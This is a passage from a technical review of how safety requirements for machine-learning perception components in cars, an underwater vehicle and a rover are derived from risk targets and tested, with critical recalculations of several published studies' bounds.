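The aircraft braking assessment used a fault tree to divide its safety objective. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, also derives scores for a learned model from a risk target, but it uses a hazard analysis, a set of failure modes and a risk budget. The paper includes no fault tree, so readers cannot check which combinations of failures the researchers considered.

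The system keeps a car in the centre of its lane on a US highway. A camera films the road, and a learned model finds the lane markings in each image. A lane tracker combines these detections over time to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller uses this estimate to steer. The car is 1.8 m wide, the lane is 3.7 m wide, and the car travels at a constant 31 m/s (about 112 km/h). The study leaves out overtaking and other manoeuvres.

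Earlier in 2025, two members of the team, Shahbeigi and Hawkins, surveyed the field in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. They found little work that traced requirements on a learned component back to the safety requirements of the whole system. They suggested supporting each link with a satisfaction argument, a written reason why meeting the lower requirements is enough to meet the higher one. The lane-centring study gives numbered justifications of this kind for every link below the perception level.

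### The levels of requirements

| Level | Requirement | Permitted failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Whole car | Stay inside the safe drivable area | 1 in 100 million per hour |
| Perception | Lateral error above 0.66 m for no more than 143 consecutive frames | 4.7 in a billion per hour |
| Perception | Extrapolate from old detections for no more than 0.94 seconds | None stated |
| Learned model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 | None stated |

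The learned component has its own level of requirements, between those for perception and those for the model. These requirements still concern driving and use units such as metres and consecutive images. The requirements on the model use scores that a machine-learning developer can measure on a test set. Accuracy is the proportion of all answers that are right, and precision is the proportion of reported markings that are real.

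Shahbeigi and colleagues allocate just under half of the car's risk budget to perception. They take the budget from a published safety model for self-driving cars and divide it using published failure rates for the cars' components. They do not explain how these rates apply to a frozen model.

A centred car has 0.95 m of free space on each side, so an error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m. Another requirement equates 0.94 seconds with 94 images, which implies 100 images a second, so the 143 frames last 1.43 seconds. The car travels 44 m in that time, and the perception requirement sets no upper limit on the error while it does. If the study's acceleration limit of 3 m/s² applies to sideways movement, the car could cross the 0.95 m of free space in 0.8 seconds. The perception requirement is therefore safe only if the controller responds gently to a sudden jump in the estimated position, and the study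 lists no requirement on the controller.

### A template for component requirements

Engineers often write requirements in a fixed sentence pattern to avoid ambiguity. In one common pattern, the lane detector's requirement would be to send the positions of the markings to the tracker whenever markings are visible. Shahbeigi and colleagues object that this wording does not specify how accurate the positions must be, how often the detector may be wrong or in which conditions the requirement applies. They propose a longer template for learned components with these elements:

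- the context, meaning the part of the operational design domain in which the requirement applies
- a condition, such as a visible marking
- a metric, such as lateral error
- the acceptance criterion, such as "at most 0.66 m"
- the number of inputs over which engineers judge the result
- the permitted probability of failure
- the confidence that engineers must have in the result

With the lane-centring study's figures, a requirement would state roughly that, on a given type of road in given weather, the lateral error of the detected markings shall not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive images, with a failure probability below 6 in 10 billion and a stated confidence. The study leaves the confidence for later work. The valet parking study's "ASIL-dependent false positive and false negative rate" would leave most of these elements blank, and the template can show which numbers are missing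 but cannot supply them.

### Four wrong outputs

The hazard analysis identified four errors the lane detector can make: reporting a marking where there is none, mistaking some other feature farther away for a marking, mistaking a closer feature for one, and missing a real marking. Shahbeigi and colleagues consider all of these dangerous except the second, because the others can pull the car sideways or off the road. For instance, if the detector keeps missing the left-hand line, the tracker calculates the wrong lane centre and the car steers towards it.

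These are failure modes with effects, as in an FMEA, but the study has no FMEA table or ratings. It sets component requirements for false markings, missed markings and long runs without a detection. One requirement has a 30 cm threshold, meant to keep road debris and scraps of worn paint from counting as lane markings. The team expects to revise this threshold after tests. The team also wants the thresholds to reflect how dangerous each error is, as in the FMEA of perception errors described later, but all errors count equally towards the accuracy limit.

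An error on a single image hardly matters, because at 100 images a second the car moves only 31 cm between images, and the tracker can fill a short gap from earlier detections. Harm requires errors in the same direction to continue without a break for more than a second. The aircraft braking component, by contrast, failed after seven misses in twelve images, in any order.

This makes the independence assumption even more important than it was for the aircraft. Suppose the detector fails on each image with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of 143 failures in a row is then p¹⁴³, which is below 6 in 10 billion if p is below 0.862. By this reasoning, a detector that is wrong in 86% of images would be good enough.

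### From 143 frames to an accuracy of 0.889

Shahbeigi and colleagues avoid this absurd result by assuming that errors persist. In their model, the chance of failure grows by 5% with each frame, and the probability of failing throughout the 143 frames must stay below 6 in 10 billion. This gives an upper bound of 0.027 on the initial failure probability, which corresponds to an accuracy of at least 0.973.

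They do not print the working. The following reconstruction, which is not part of the study, reproduces their bound. It multiplies the 143 chances together:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = p¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³.

Setting this product equal to 6 in 10 billion gives p = 0.027.

However, the chance of failure passes 1 just after the 75th frame and reaches about 27 at the last one. A probability cannot exceed 1, so almost half the factors in the product are meaningless. They make the product too large and the bound too strict.

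Another error makes the bound too lenient. The budgets for the car and for perception are per hour, but the calculation applies its limit to a single run of 143 frames. An hour contains about 2,500 separate runs of that length. If each had a 6 in 10 billion chance of failing, the chance of a failure in an hour would be about 1.5 in a million, which is 150 times the budget for the whole car.

The table below shows how the required accuracy depends on the assumed growth. The last column corrects both errors by capping the chance of failure at 1, applying the limit of 6 in 10 billion to a whole hour, and allowing a run to start at any of the hour's 360,000 frames.

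| Growth in failure chance per frame | Accuracy required by the study's formula | Accuracy required after both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.138 | 0.212 |
| 3% | 0.894 | 0.754 |
| 5% | 0.973 | 0.834 |
| 10% | 0.999 | 0.918 |
| 20% | above 0.99999 | 0.968 |

Shahbeigi and colleagues set the requirement at 0.889 instead of 0.973, which permits four times as many errors. They say they balanced the bound against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results" and regard 0.889 as a practical lower limit that still supports the safety target. The mitigations presumably include the tracker, but the study reports neither the validation results nor how much any of the mitigations reduces the risk.

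At this step, the model's accuracy therefore no longer follows from the safety target. A designer may well have good reasons for relaxing a conservative bound, and in the corrected calculation 0.889 is enough if the growth is 5%. But it is not enough if the growth reaches about 8%, and the study offers no measurement to support either figure. If the validation results mainly showed what the detector could achieve, the requirement was fitted to the detector, which is the danger with the accuracy targets that the National Academies describe.

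More basically, accuracy is a poor measure of long runs of errors. On a repaired stretch of road 45 m long, for example, the detector might follow a seam of tar instead of the painted line. The car would cross the stretch in about 1.45 seconds, long enough to violate the perception requirement. If this happened once in 100 hours, the errors would lower the detector's accuracy by only about 4 in a million, but the requirement permits only one such violation in about 213 million hours.

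Shahbeigi and colleagues recognise that probabilities cannot account for errors of this kind. They want developers to eliminate systematic failures. If testers can reproduce a failure, the earlier assumptions are invalid and the team must go back through the safety process. This rule is sensible, but it works only for failures that somebody finds.

For the aircraft, Pai had the option of testing the component directly, with about 15,000 approaches to a sign. A direct test is impractical here because the car would have to drive for about 640 million hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that perception fails less than 4.7 times in a billion hours. The argument therefore has to rest on the derivation and on evidence about how errors cluster. Engineers could get some of that evidence from recorded drives by counting how often runs of 5, 10 or 20 errors occur and comparing the counts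 with the assumed growth of 5%.

### Recall, precision and position

Shahbeigi and colleagues derive the limits on recall and precision by combining two bounds. The first is the bound of 0.027 on all errors, which they use here although they had relaxed it to 0.111 for accuracy. The second is a bound of 0.798 on the proportion of images in which the detector reports no marking, either because it missed one or because there was none. The tracker has to extrapolate in both cases, and it may do so for at most 94 images.

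That figure follows from treating the images as independent, because 0.798 to the power of 94 is about 6 in 10 billion. With the team's assumed 5% growth in errors, the same method would give about 0.083, so the detector would have to report a marking in roughly 92% of images instead of 20%.

The team explored combinations of errors that satisfy both bounds and arrived at a recall above 0.910 and a precision above 0.995. These limits are stricter than the bounds alone require. A detector could report markings in 20.2% of images, be wrong in 2.7% of all images, and still satisfy both bounds. Its precision would be only 0.866 if all its errors were false markings, and its recall could be as low as 0.882 if they were all missed markings. The published limits must therefore depend on a further assumption, perhaps about how often markings are present.

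The published limits also do not guarantee the bound of 0.027. At a recall of 0.910, the detector can miss 9% of markings. If 90% of images contain markings, the misses alone affect 8.1% of images, three times the bound. The accuracy requirement of 0.889 is redundant, because any detector that meets the limits on recall and precision has an accuracy of at least 0.905.

All these scores also depend on what counts as a correct detection. *LSM* (2024), a paper that proposes a safety metric for lane detection, reports that benchmarks typically accept a pixel within about 10 to 30 pixels of the true marking. Recall measured this way cannot be compared directly with a limit in metres. The labels can also be wrong. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and repeated only 81% of their earlier labels on average. Lane markings are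 easier to label than web pages, but a precision of 0.995 allows only one in 200 detected markings to be counted as false, including any counted as false because of a labelling mistake.

The last requirement is that the mean squared position error of correctly detected markings must be below "0.66 m", to match the perception requirement. But mean squared error is measured in square metres, and 0.66 m² corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 m. Keeping the typical error to 0.66 m would require a limit of about 0.44 m². Even then, an average over many images would not show whether the large errors came one after another.

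### Splitting the operational design domain

The numbers so far apply to a single set of conditions. To cover the rest, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational design domain into partial operational domains, each a subset of the conditions, such as a highway in sunshine or the same highway in rain. Engineers start with one partial domain and change the attributes that affect the model one at a time. Road surface quality is worth including because it affects lane detection, but air temperature may not be. They record the attributes they leave out so that a reviewer can compare the combined partial domains with the full operational design domain.

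Every set of performance requirements then applies to a stated list of partial domains. This resembles the separate accuracy levels that the National Academies favour. But the study derives numbers only for its starting domain. It does not show whether the same limits would apply in rain or how the hourly risk budget should be divided between wet and dry roads.

The number of partial domains can grow quickly. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, apply the idea to damaged or disturbed cameras. They start from an existing list of thirty causes of poor images, drop those that affect only the frame rate or lose frames, and give each remaining cause a few states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. They then combine the states within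 five groups and remove combinations that make no sense:

| Group | Example | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cameras | Misaligned lens | 72 |
| Change over time | Ageing electronics | 36 |
| Use | Scratched lens | 108 |
| Environment | Low light | 12 |
| Interaction with the vehicle | Distortion by the windscreen | 24 |

That makes 252 situations if engineers treat each group separately. But a scratched lens in low light belongs to two groups, and combining all five groups freely would produce about 80 million situations. The paper leaves the choice of the most critical ones to future work. Even without the combinations, testing would take about 6.7 million independent samples if each of the 252 situations needed the 26,393 that Pai calculated for the aircraft.

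### AMLAS and the SMIRK braking system

The lane-centring study builds on AMLAS, York's general method for assuring learned components. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers must supply the system's safety requirements and acceptable risk targets, because AMLAS does not generate them. If analysis of the model's outputs reveals a new failure mode, the team has to report it to the people assessing the whole system, who may need to change the risk rating of a hazard.

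Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out in their survey that AMLAS requires engineers to justify the step from system requirements to model requirements but gives no detailed procedure for it. Pai found a similar gap in earlier automotive work. In the later *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues outline what the step could look like for stop signs. Engineers first decide how many signs a car may miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. They divide this by the number of signs the car will meet over that distance to get the permitted probability of missing each one. The frame rate and the decision software then determine how many images of a sign the detector must get right. The final requirement is to detect stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 m, but the paper gives no figures for the intermediate steps.

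The detection targets for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, have a different origin. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built the system in a simulator and published a complete AMLAS safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They limited the conditions to a rural road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h and at most one pedestrian. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, the learned component checks the camera image for a pedestrian.

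A hazard analysis identified two dangers: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. The team judged a missed pedestrian more severe, but a driver can still brake in that case, whereas nobody can counteract an unwanted emergency stop. The requirements include an accuracy of 93% within 80 m and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 m. In 99% of five-image sequences, the component must also miss any given pedestrian in at most one image.

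None of these numbers comes from a risk target. Borg and colleagues say they took the 93% from AMLAS, where it appears only as an example of how to write a requirement. They then checked it in a feasibility study and in tests of the whole system. Such tests can show that 93% is enough for the car to brake in the simulated scenarios, but not how many pedestrians the system would miss per hour of driving.

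The five-image rule comes from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020). That study allowed at most one miss in five images because the next component in its system ignored changes that appeared in only one image. That system's camera took 30 images a second and SMIRK's takes ten, so five images cover half a second in SMIRK instead of a sixth.

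The rule is also stricter than the 7% limit. If a detector misses 7% of images and the misses are independent, about 96% of its five-image sequences contain at most one miss. To reach 99%, it could miss at most about 3.3% of images.

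## An underwater vehicle: checking the number assigned to the learned component

Pai and the York researchers derived numerical requirements for a learned model from a risk target, but they published no test of a model against those requirements. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) focuses on such testing. It describes how to derive a maximum failure probability for a classifier from a hazard, and how to estimate whether the classifier stays below it.

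The main case study is an autonomous underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and wind-farm cables. The vehicle follows waypoints, recognises the objects it must inspect, keeps a minimum distance from them and then steers into a docking cage. The team simulated a BlueROV2, a small robot with eight thrusters, as the vehicle. YOLOv3, a widely used object-detection network, detects six kinds of object in the camera images: the docking cage, a pipe, a floating ball and three kinds of container for gas or oil. The team collected the training images in a large simulated pool and ran the missions in a simulated copy of its laboratory's wave tank.

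### From guide words to a fault tree

Dong and colleagues looked for hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Experts apply guide words such as "no", "more", "late" or "wrong" to each flow of material or data in a system. Like an FMEA, a HAZOP works forward from a deviation to its effects. The team applied "wrong value" to the data that pass from object detection to path planning. They listed misclassification as a cause. The consequences they listed were erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection. One of their remedies is to require a minimum reliability from the classifier on critical objects.

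*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) analyses the same vehicle more fully, including data collection, labelling and the layers of the network. For example, if people label images wrongly, the network becomes less accurate. The paper's table lists two remedies for this. The first is to keep the classifier's accuracy or reliability for critical objects above "X". This is circular, because it answers low accuracy with a demand for high accuracy, and it leaves the value of X open. The second is to check the labels, which a developer can act on.

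A line of a HAZOP can list several causes and consequences, so it does not convert directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues therefore write out each scenario as a chain of events. One chain starts with a misclassified object and leads through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance. The analysts then combine chains that end in the same event as branches of one tree and choose the gates that join them. The published tree has "loss of a safe distance to assets" at the top and misclassification among its basic events, but it is incomplete and contains no probabilities.

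### A target without a number

To get a requirement from the finished tree, engineers would try combinations of basic-event probabilities and choose the most practical one. If the classifier missed its target, they would retrain it or improve other parts. The "most practical" criterion allows engineers to set the target to match what the classifier can already do, which is also a weakness of the lane-centring study.

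Dong and colleagues never carry out this calculation, because they have no tolerable probability for the top event, so their safety case gives the limit on the classifier only as a symbol, P_req. They review several principles that regulators use. For example, British law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they favour a comparison with human divers or the operators of remotely controlled robots, but they lack statistics on how often either gets too close to a pipeline. Zhao, a member of the team, expects regulators or industry standards to supply such targets eventually (*Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, slides, 2021).

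Replacing the symbol with a number requires three inputs that the study does not give. As an invented example, suppose that the vehicle is allowed to lose its safe distance because of misclassification on at most 1 mission in 1,000, that it encounters 20 objects per mission, and that 1 misclassification in 10 brings it too close. The classifier may then misclassify at most 1 object in 2,000.

### How often each input occurs

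P_req would limit the probability that the classifier gets the next random input wrong. This is Pai's failure probability, which weights each input by how often it occurs. Software engineers call these frequencies the operational profile.

An operational profile adds to an operational design domain by specifying how often each condition arises. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) emphasizes this difference for automated vehicles and applies it to chatbots. It cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. Giving a single reliability figure for the model requires assuming how often users bring each kind of task.

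Dong and colleagues divide the possible inputs into m small cells and write the failure probability λ as a weighted sum:

λ = Op₁ × λ₁ + Op₂ × λ₂ + … + Opₘ × λₘ.

Here Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the model misclassifies an input from that cell.

In an invented example with only three cells, the classifier is allowed to misclassify at most 1 object in 100. The same trained model is used at a new wind farm and on an old pipeline.

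| Input | Error rate | Share at the wind farm | Share on the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean object, clear water | 0.002 | 80% | 40% |
| Clean object, murky water | 0.02 | 18% | 40% |
| Object covered in marine growth | 0.15 | 2% | 20% |

At the wind farm, the sum is 0.0016 + 0.0036 + 0.0030 = 0.0082, so the model meets the target. On the pipeline, the sum is 0.0008 + 0.0080 + 0.0300 = 0.0388, almost four times the target.

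The result for the wind farm is fragile too. The model would miss the target if the share of overgrown objects there rose from 2% to a little over 3% and the share of clean objects in clear water fell by the same amount. Marine growth increases every year, and engineers would need about 750 independent sightings to estimate a share of 2% to within one percentage point.

### Estimating the error cell by cell

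Dong and colleagues first demonstrate the method on a made-up dataset of points in a square, each belonging to one of two classes.

1. They divide the square into cells. The cells have to be so small that all the points in a cell belong to the same class. From the distances between points of different classes, the team chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. They estimate the operational profile. A standard technique, kernel density estimation, places a small smooth hump on every data point and adds up the humps. The height of the resulting surface shows how likely the next point is to fall in each cell.
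3. They estimate the error rate in each cell by drawing random points from it and counting how many the model misclassifies.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its probability and add up the results. The uncertainty of the individual estimates carries through to the total.

The third step requires the correct class for each cell. If a cell contains labelled data of one class, the team uses that class. If it contains data of both classes, they cautiously assume that the model is always wrong there. If it is empty, they have the model classify random points in the cell and treat the majority answer as correct. This is a serious weakness, because a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell gets a perfect score for it. Dong and colleagues recognise that the rule fails in regions where the model performs very badly, and suggest asking people to label those. But somebody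 first has to find these regions, which matter most for safety.

The table compares the estimates with ordinary test results for the square and for two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Adversarial training means training a model on images with small disturbances designed to mislead it, so that it becomes less sensitive to them.

| Model | Errors on the test set | Estimated failure probability |
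|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| MNIST, ordinary training | 2.4% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.1% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.3% | 9.7% |

The failure probability estimated for MNIST is about a fiftieth of the test error, and the one for CIFAR-10 is almost four times the test error. The two columns should be closer, because the method assumes that the dataset represents the operational profile, and in that case the error rate on a fresh test set already estimates the failure probability. They differ partly because the method tests many slightly disturbed versions of each image. The MNIST estimate also seems to include training images, since it uses 70,000 samples, the size of the whole collection, and the model was trained on 60,000 of those images.

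For CIFAR-10, which model looks safer depends on the measure. The ordinary model makes half as many errors on the test set, but the adversarially trained model has a third of the estimated failure probability. To choose between them, an engineer must know whether the random disturbances resemble the variation in the camera's images. Dong and colleagues assume that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, and they accept that a safety case would have to justify this. Changes in lighting, for instance, follow patterns, so they do not produce all of those inputs equally often.

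The paper's upper bound, given with 97.5% confidence, may also be too low. For the points in the square, it is 0.004899, barely above the estimate of 0.004891. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, but the published bound adds 1.96 times the figure the paper lists as the variance. If that figure is correctly labelled, the bound should be about 0.0088.

In another test, the method agreed with plain random sampling (100,000 samples) on CORONET, a decision tree that predicts how severe COVID-19 will be in cancer patients. But CORONET has only 11 inputs, far fewer than a camera image.

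### From points to camera images

A point in the square has two coordinates, while an image from the underwater vehicle has 196,608 numbers (256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each). Even dividing the range of each number in half would produce too many cells to count, since the total has over 59,000 digits.

Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image into eight numbers, and estimate the operational profile from those. They now draw a random sample of the collected images instead of trying to cover all possible images. They test disturbed versions of each sampled image and calculate a weighted average of the error rates. The result covers only the collected images and disturbed versions of them. If the vehicle never encountered a pipe half buried in sand during its missions in the simulated tank, the estimate does not account for such pipes.

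Dong and colleagues count only the first image in which an object appears, so that successive inputs are roughly independent. This avoids the difficulty Pai faced with twelve nearly identical frames, but the estimate does not show whether the vehicle keeps recognising the object as it approaches. They leave tracking, position and detection timing for later work, although all three affect the distance to a pipeline. They also removed images with several kinds of object, which a real inspection would produce all the time.

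For the vehicle itself, a graph of the estimates shows that adversarial training lowers the failure probability. However, the network's average precision, the usual score for object detectors, fell from 0.917 to 0.854 on the test images. The largest drop, from 0.911 to 0.715, was for the docking cage, which the vehicle has to find to end its mission safely. Because P_req has no value, neither version of the network can be judged to pass or fail.

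Dong and colleagues repeated the exercise with a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training cut the average precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and the score for the one-way sign fell from 0.99 to 0.52. They concluded that such a large loss of accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the component less reliable.

The calculation depends on the operational profile, which developers rarely know. They often deliberately distort the profile in their data by collecting similar numbers of images of every object, so that the network learns each one well. Dong and colleagues propose reweighting the data with expert knowledge or records from similar products, and updating the profile while the vehicle is in service. They doubt that any existing method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions.

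### One guarantee for each situation

The weighted sum produces a single number, which can hide both a bad situation and a lack of evidence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) warns that estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes a lot of data, as Pai's 26,393 samples also suggest, and asks engineers to quantify the remaining uncertainty. Operational records may also lack detail, such as which type of failure occurred. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) derives worst-case limits on the failure probability that account for such gaps.

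Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep the situations apart. They divide the operational design domain by features such as weather and time of day, and give the component a separate guarantee for each combination. Every guarantee consists of an estimated success rate and a measure of uncertainty. If the component has succeeded r times and failed s times in a situation, then, with the authors' usual settings,

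estimated success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2),

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2).

With no data, the estimated success rate is one half and the uncertainty is 1. If the system cannot determine which situation it is in, it splits the evidence among the possible situations in proportion to their probability. For instance, when rain is 80% likely, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

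The first test simulated eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, each with a known failure rate. After 5,000 rounds, the estimates had settled close to the true rates but were less certain for rare combinations. The simulation always revealed the true situation, so it did not test how the method splits evidence.

Herd and colleagues then trained YOLOv12, a newer network in the same family as the underwater vehicle's, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images. The table shows how many of the people in the validation images the network detected.

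| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The result for fog barely affects the overall recall, which would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points if the network had missed all 22 people there. But 22 people are too few for a firm conclusion. Under the method's assumptions, the true recall in fog at dawn or dusk lies between about 10% and 44% with 95% probability. Herd and colleagues would respond by restricting the car's use in such conditions or collecting more data in them.

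CUBICS can also combine the situations into one overall guarantee, weighting each by how often it occurs. For people, the combined recall is the same 0.653, but the uncertainty is 21 times higher than when all the data are pooled. The weights come from the mix of weather in the dataset, which may not match the weather where the car will drive.

The guarantees for rare situations depend heavily on correct weather labels. If 1% of the clear daytime observations were mislabelled as fog at dawn or dusk, then by the formulas above the estimated recall in fog would double to 0.51 and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030. Herd and colleagues simulated this kind of mislabelling and acknowledge that it makes the estimates too optimistic, but they report that it raises the uncertainty. Their formula lowers the uncertainty instead, because it counts every misplaced observation as additional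 evidence.

Some difficulties from the earlier cases remain. CUBICS treats all misses within a situation as independent and equally serious, whether the person is next to the car or far away. Misses may cluster in conditions that the categories do not capture, such as dark clothing at night. Finer categories would help, but each would need its own evidence. Repeating the aircraft test of about 15,000 failure-free approaches for eight situations would take about 120,000 approaches. Engineers could accept a higher failure rate in rare situations because those situations add little to the weighted sum, but they would then again need a reliable operational profile.

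### A probability that changes on the road

CUBICS uses the average failure rate for fog, even if the car's current image is unusually bad. In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) instead check each image as it arrives. They simulate a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that closely follow a human-driven one. A neural network reads the speed-limit signs, and a monitor called SafeML checks whether the reading is reliable.

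SafeML compares the new image with the training images of the sign that the network predicted. For each of the three colour channels, it measures how far the brightness values differ and calculates how likely such a difference would be by chance. If that probability is 1% or less in any channel, SafeML flags the image. In one test, it flagged a very dark image of a partly hidden 70 km/h sign, which the network had misclassified as a 60 km/h sign.

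The flag goes into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that feed into it. A fault tree's AND gate is a simple case, in which the output is certain if all the inputs occur and impossible otherwise. A Bayesian network also allows probabilities in between, and recalculates the others whenever it receives new information. Arshadizadeh and colleagues used a Bayesian network rather than a fault tree. Theirs combines the sign, the flag, the vehicle's speed, the distance to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors, and calculates the probability of each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

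In one example, the network read a 30 km/h sign as 60 while the vehicle was travelling at 40. Without a flag, the vehicle appeared to be within the limit. The most probable state was "fully safe", at 42%, and the probability of a critical failure was 4%. With the flag, the probability of a critical failure rose to 54% and that of "fully safe" fell to 2%, so the vehicle switched to a more cautious driving mode.

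An invented example shows how this replaces a fixed probability in a fault tree. Suppose the network misreads 1 sign in 100, and the monitor flags 80% of the misread signs and 3% of the others. The probability of a misreading is then about 21% after a flag and about 0.2% without one. The network still misreads 1 sign in 100, but the vehicle can now slow down for most of the misread signs. The remaining danger is a misread sign with no flag, which happens for 2 signs in 1,000. In the fault tree, an AND gate would join the misreading and the missed flag, and the analyst could not treat them as independent.

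The platooning study does not provide the numbers for such a calculation. Its results table for the monitor lists ten cases, of which SafeML flagged eight, including two in which the network had read the sign correctly. The team acknowledges that SafeML also misses some misread signs, but gives no rate for either kind of error. Even a perfectly calibrated monitor with these settings would flag between 1% and 3% of ordinary signs. It might also miss a clean, well-lit sign that the network confuses with another, because the brightness values would look normal.

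The probabilities inside the Bayesian network also need evidence, and Arshadizadeh and colleagues do not explain where theirs come from. One result suggests that the values are not yet consistent. After a flag, "fully safe" is more probable if the vehicle exceeds the limit it has read by 30 km/h (3.0%) than if it keeps to that limit (2.4%). Qi and colleagues also sketched a Bayesian network for the underwater vehicle, with probabilities chosen only for illustration, and they expect experts to supply the real ones.

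## A rover and a driverless train: fault trees that include insufficiencies

Misclassification is a basic event in the underwater vehicle's fault tree, which does not record what makes the classifier fail. Siemens engineers have developed a kind of fault tree that separates broken parts from functional insufficiencies. They tried it on a small rover and planned to use it for obstacle detection on driverless trains, where experts disagree about how good the detection has to be.

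### A fault tree for each component

Classic fault trees are organised by hazard. The causes inside one component can therefore be spread over several trees, and an engineer who changes the component has to find them all. Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mackel gave each component its own tree in *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees* (2004). Engineers can keep these component fault trees in a library and connect them in the same way that the components are connected.

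Zeller, Kupriyanov and Beck (2021), in *PANORover*, describe the parts of a component's fault tree. An output failure mode is a failure visible at the component's output, such as a camera sending no image, and an input failure mode is one that arrives from another component. Basic events begin inside the component. Gates connect basic events and input failure modes to output failure modes. The analyst builds the system's tree by linking each output failure mode to an input failure mode of the next component. According to *ArChes* (2021), removing the input and output elements leaves a classic fault tree, so the cut sets are the same.

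Engineers from Siemens and Bosch compared classic fault trees with component fault trees on two industrial systems. For one system, a display that combines satellite positions with sensor readings, the classic trees for total and partial loss of position data differed in only one gate, so the analysts did much of the work twice. Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Reliability and Safety*, report that component trees avoid this repetition. They can also expose gaps, because a team that needs to know what could corrupt its component's input has to ask the team that supplies it, which may never have considered the question. Approval authorities still expect classic trees, however, and the one the engineers generated for the second system was correct but hard to read.

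Höfig and colleagues also warn against copying a component's tree to represent a redundant second component. The copy has its own basic events, so the analysis treats the two components' failures as independent. That assumption would be badly wrong for two copies of the same learned model, which make the same mistakes.

### Deficiencies and mitigations

The component fault and deficiency tree adds two elements. Zeller developed it at Siemens in 2022 and applied it to the rover in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning* (2023). The table explains the main elements with examples invented for a pedestrian detector.

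| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input failure mode | A failure that arrives from another component | The camera sends no image |
| Basic event | A failure that begins inside the component | The processor crashes |
| Deficiency | A functional insufficiency together with its triggering condition | The detector misses people in dark clothing when the light is dim |
| Mitigation | A measure against a failure or deficiency | A check that stops the vehicle when the light is too dim |
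| Output failure mode | A failure visible at the component's output | The detector reports no pedestrian although one is there |

The remaining elements are gates, connections and the smaller trees of any parts inside the component.

A deficiency enters the tree in the same way as a basic event, although nothing has broken. A mitigated deficiency leads to a hazard only if the mitigation fails, so a classic fault tree would join the deficiency and the mitigation's failure with an AND gate.

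### The rover

The rover is a self-driving toy vehicle. A person steers it by remote control, but it brakes automatically for obstacles and overrides the driver if necessary. One control unit drives the motors and reads the short-range distance sensors, which were infrared in 2021 and ultrasonic in the 2023 analysis. A second unit runs the camera's neural network, a YOLO model that detects pedestrians. Sensor fusion combines the sensor and camera data, and a planner selects the rover's response.

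Zeller considered two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. He built a fault tree for each component in the rover's design model and worked from the motors back to the sensors. The analysis was qualitative, so he looked for combinations of failures and deficiencies without assigning them probabilities.

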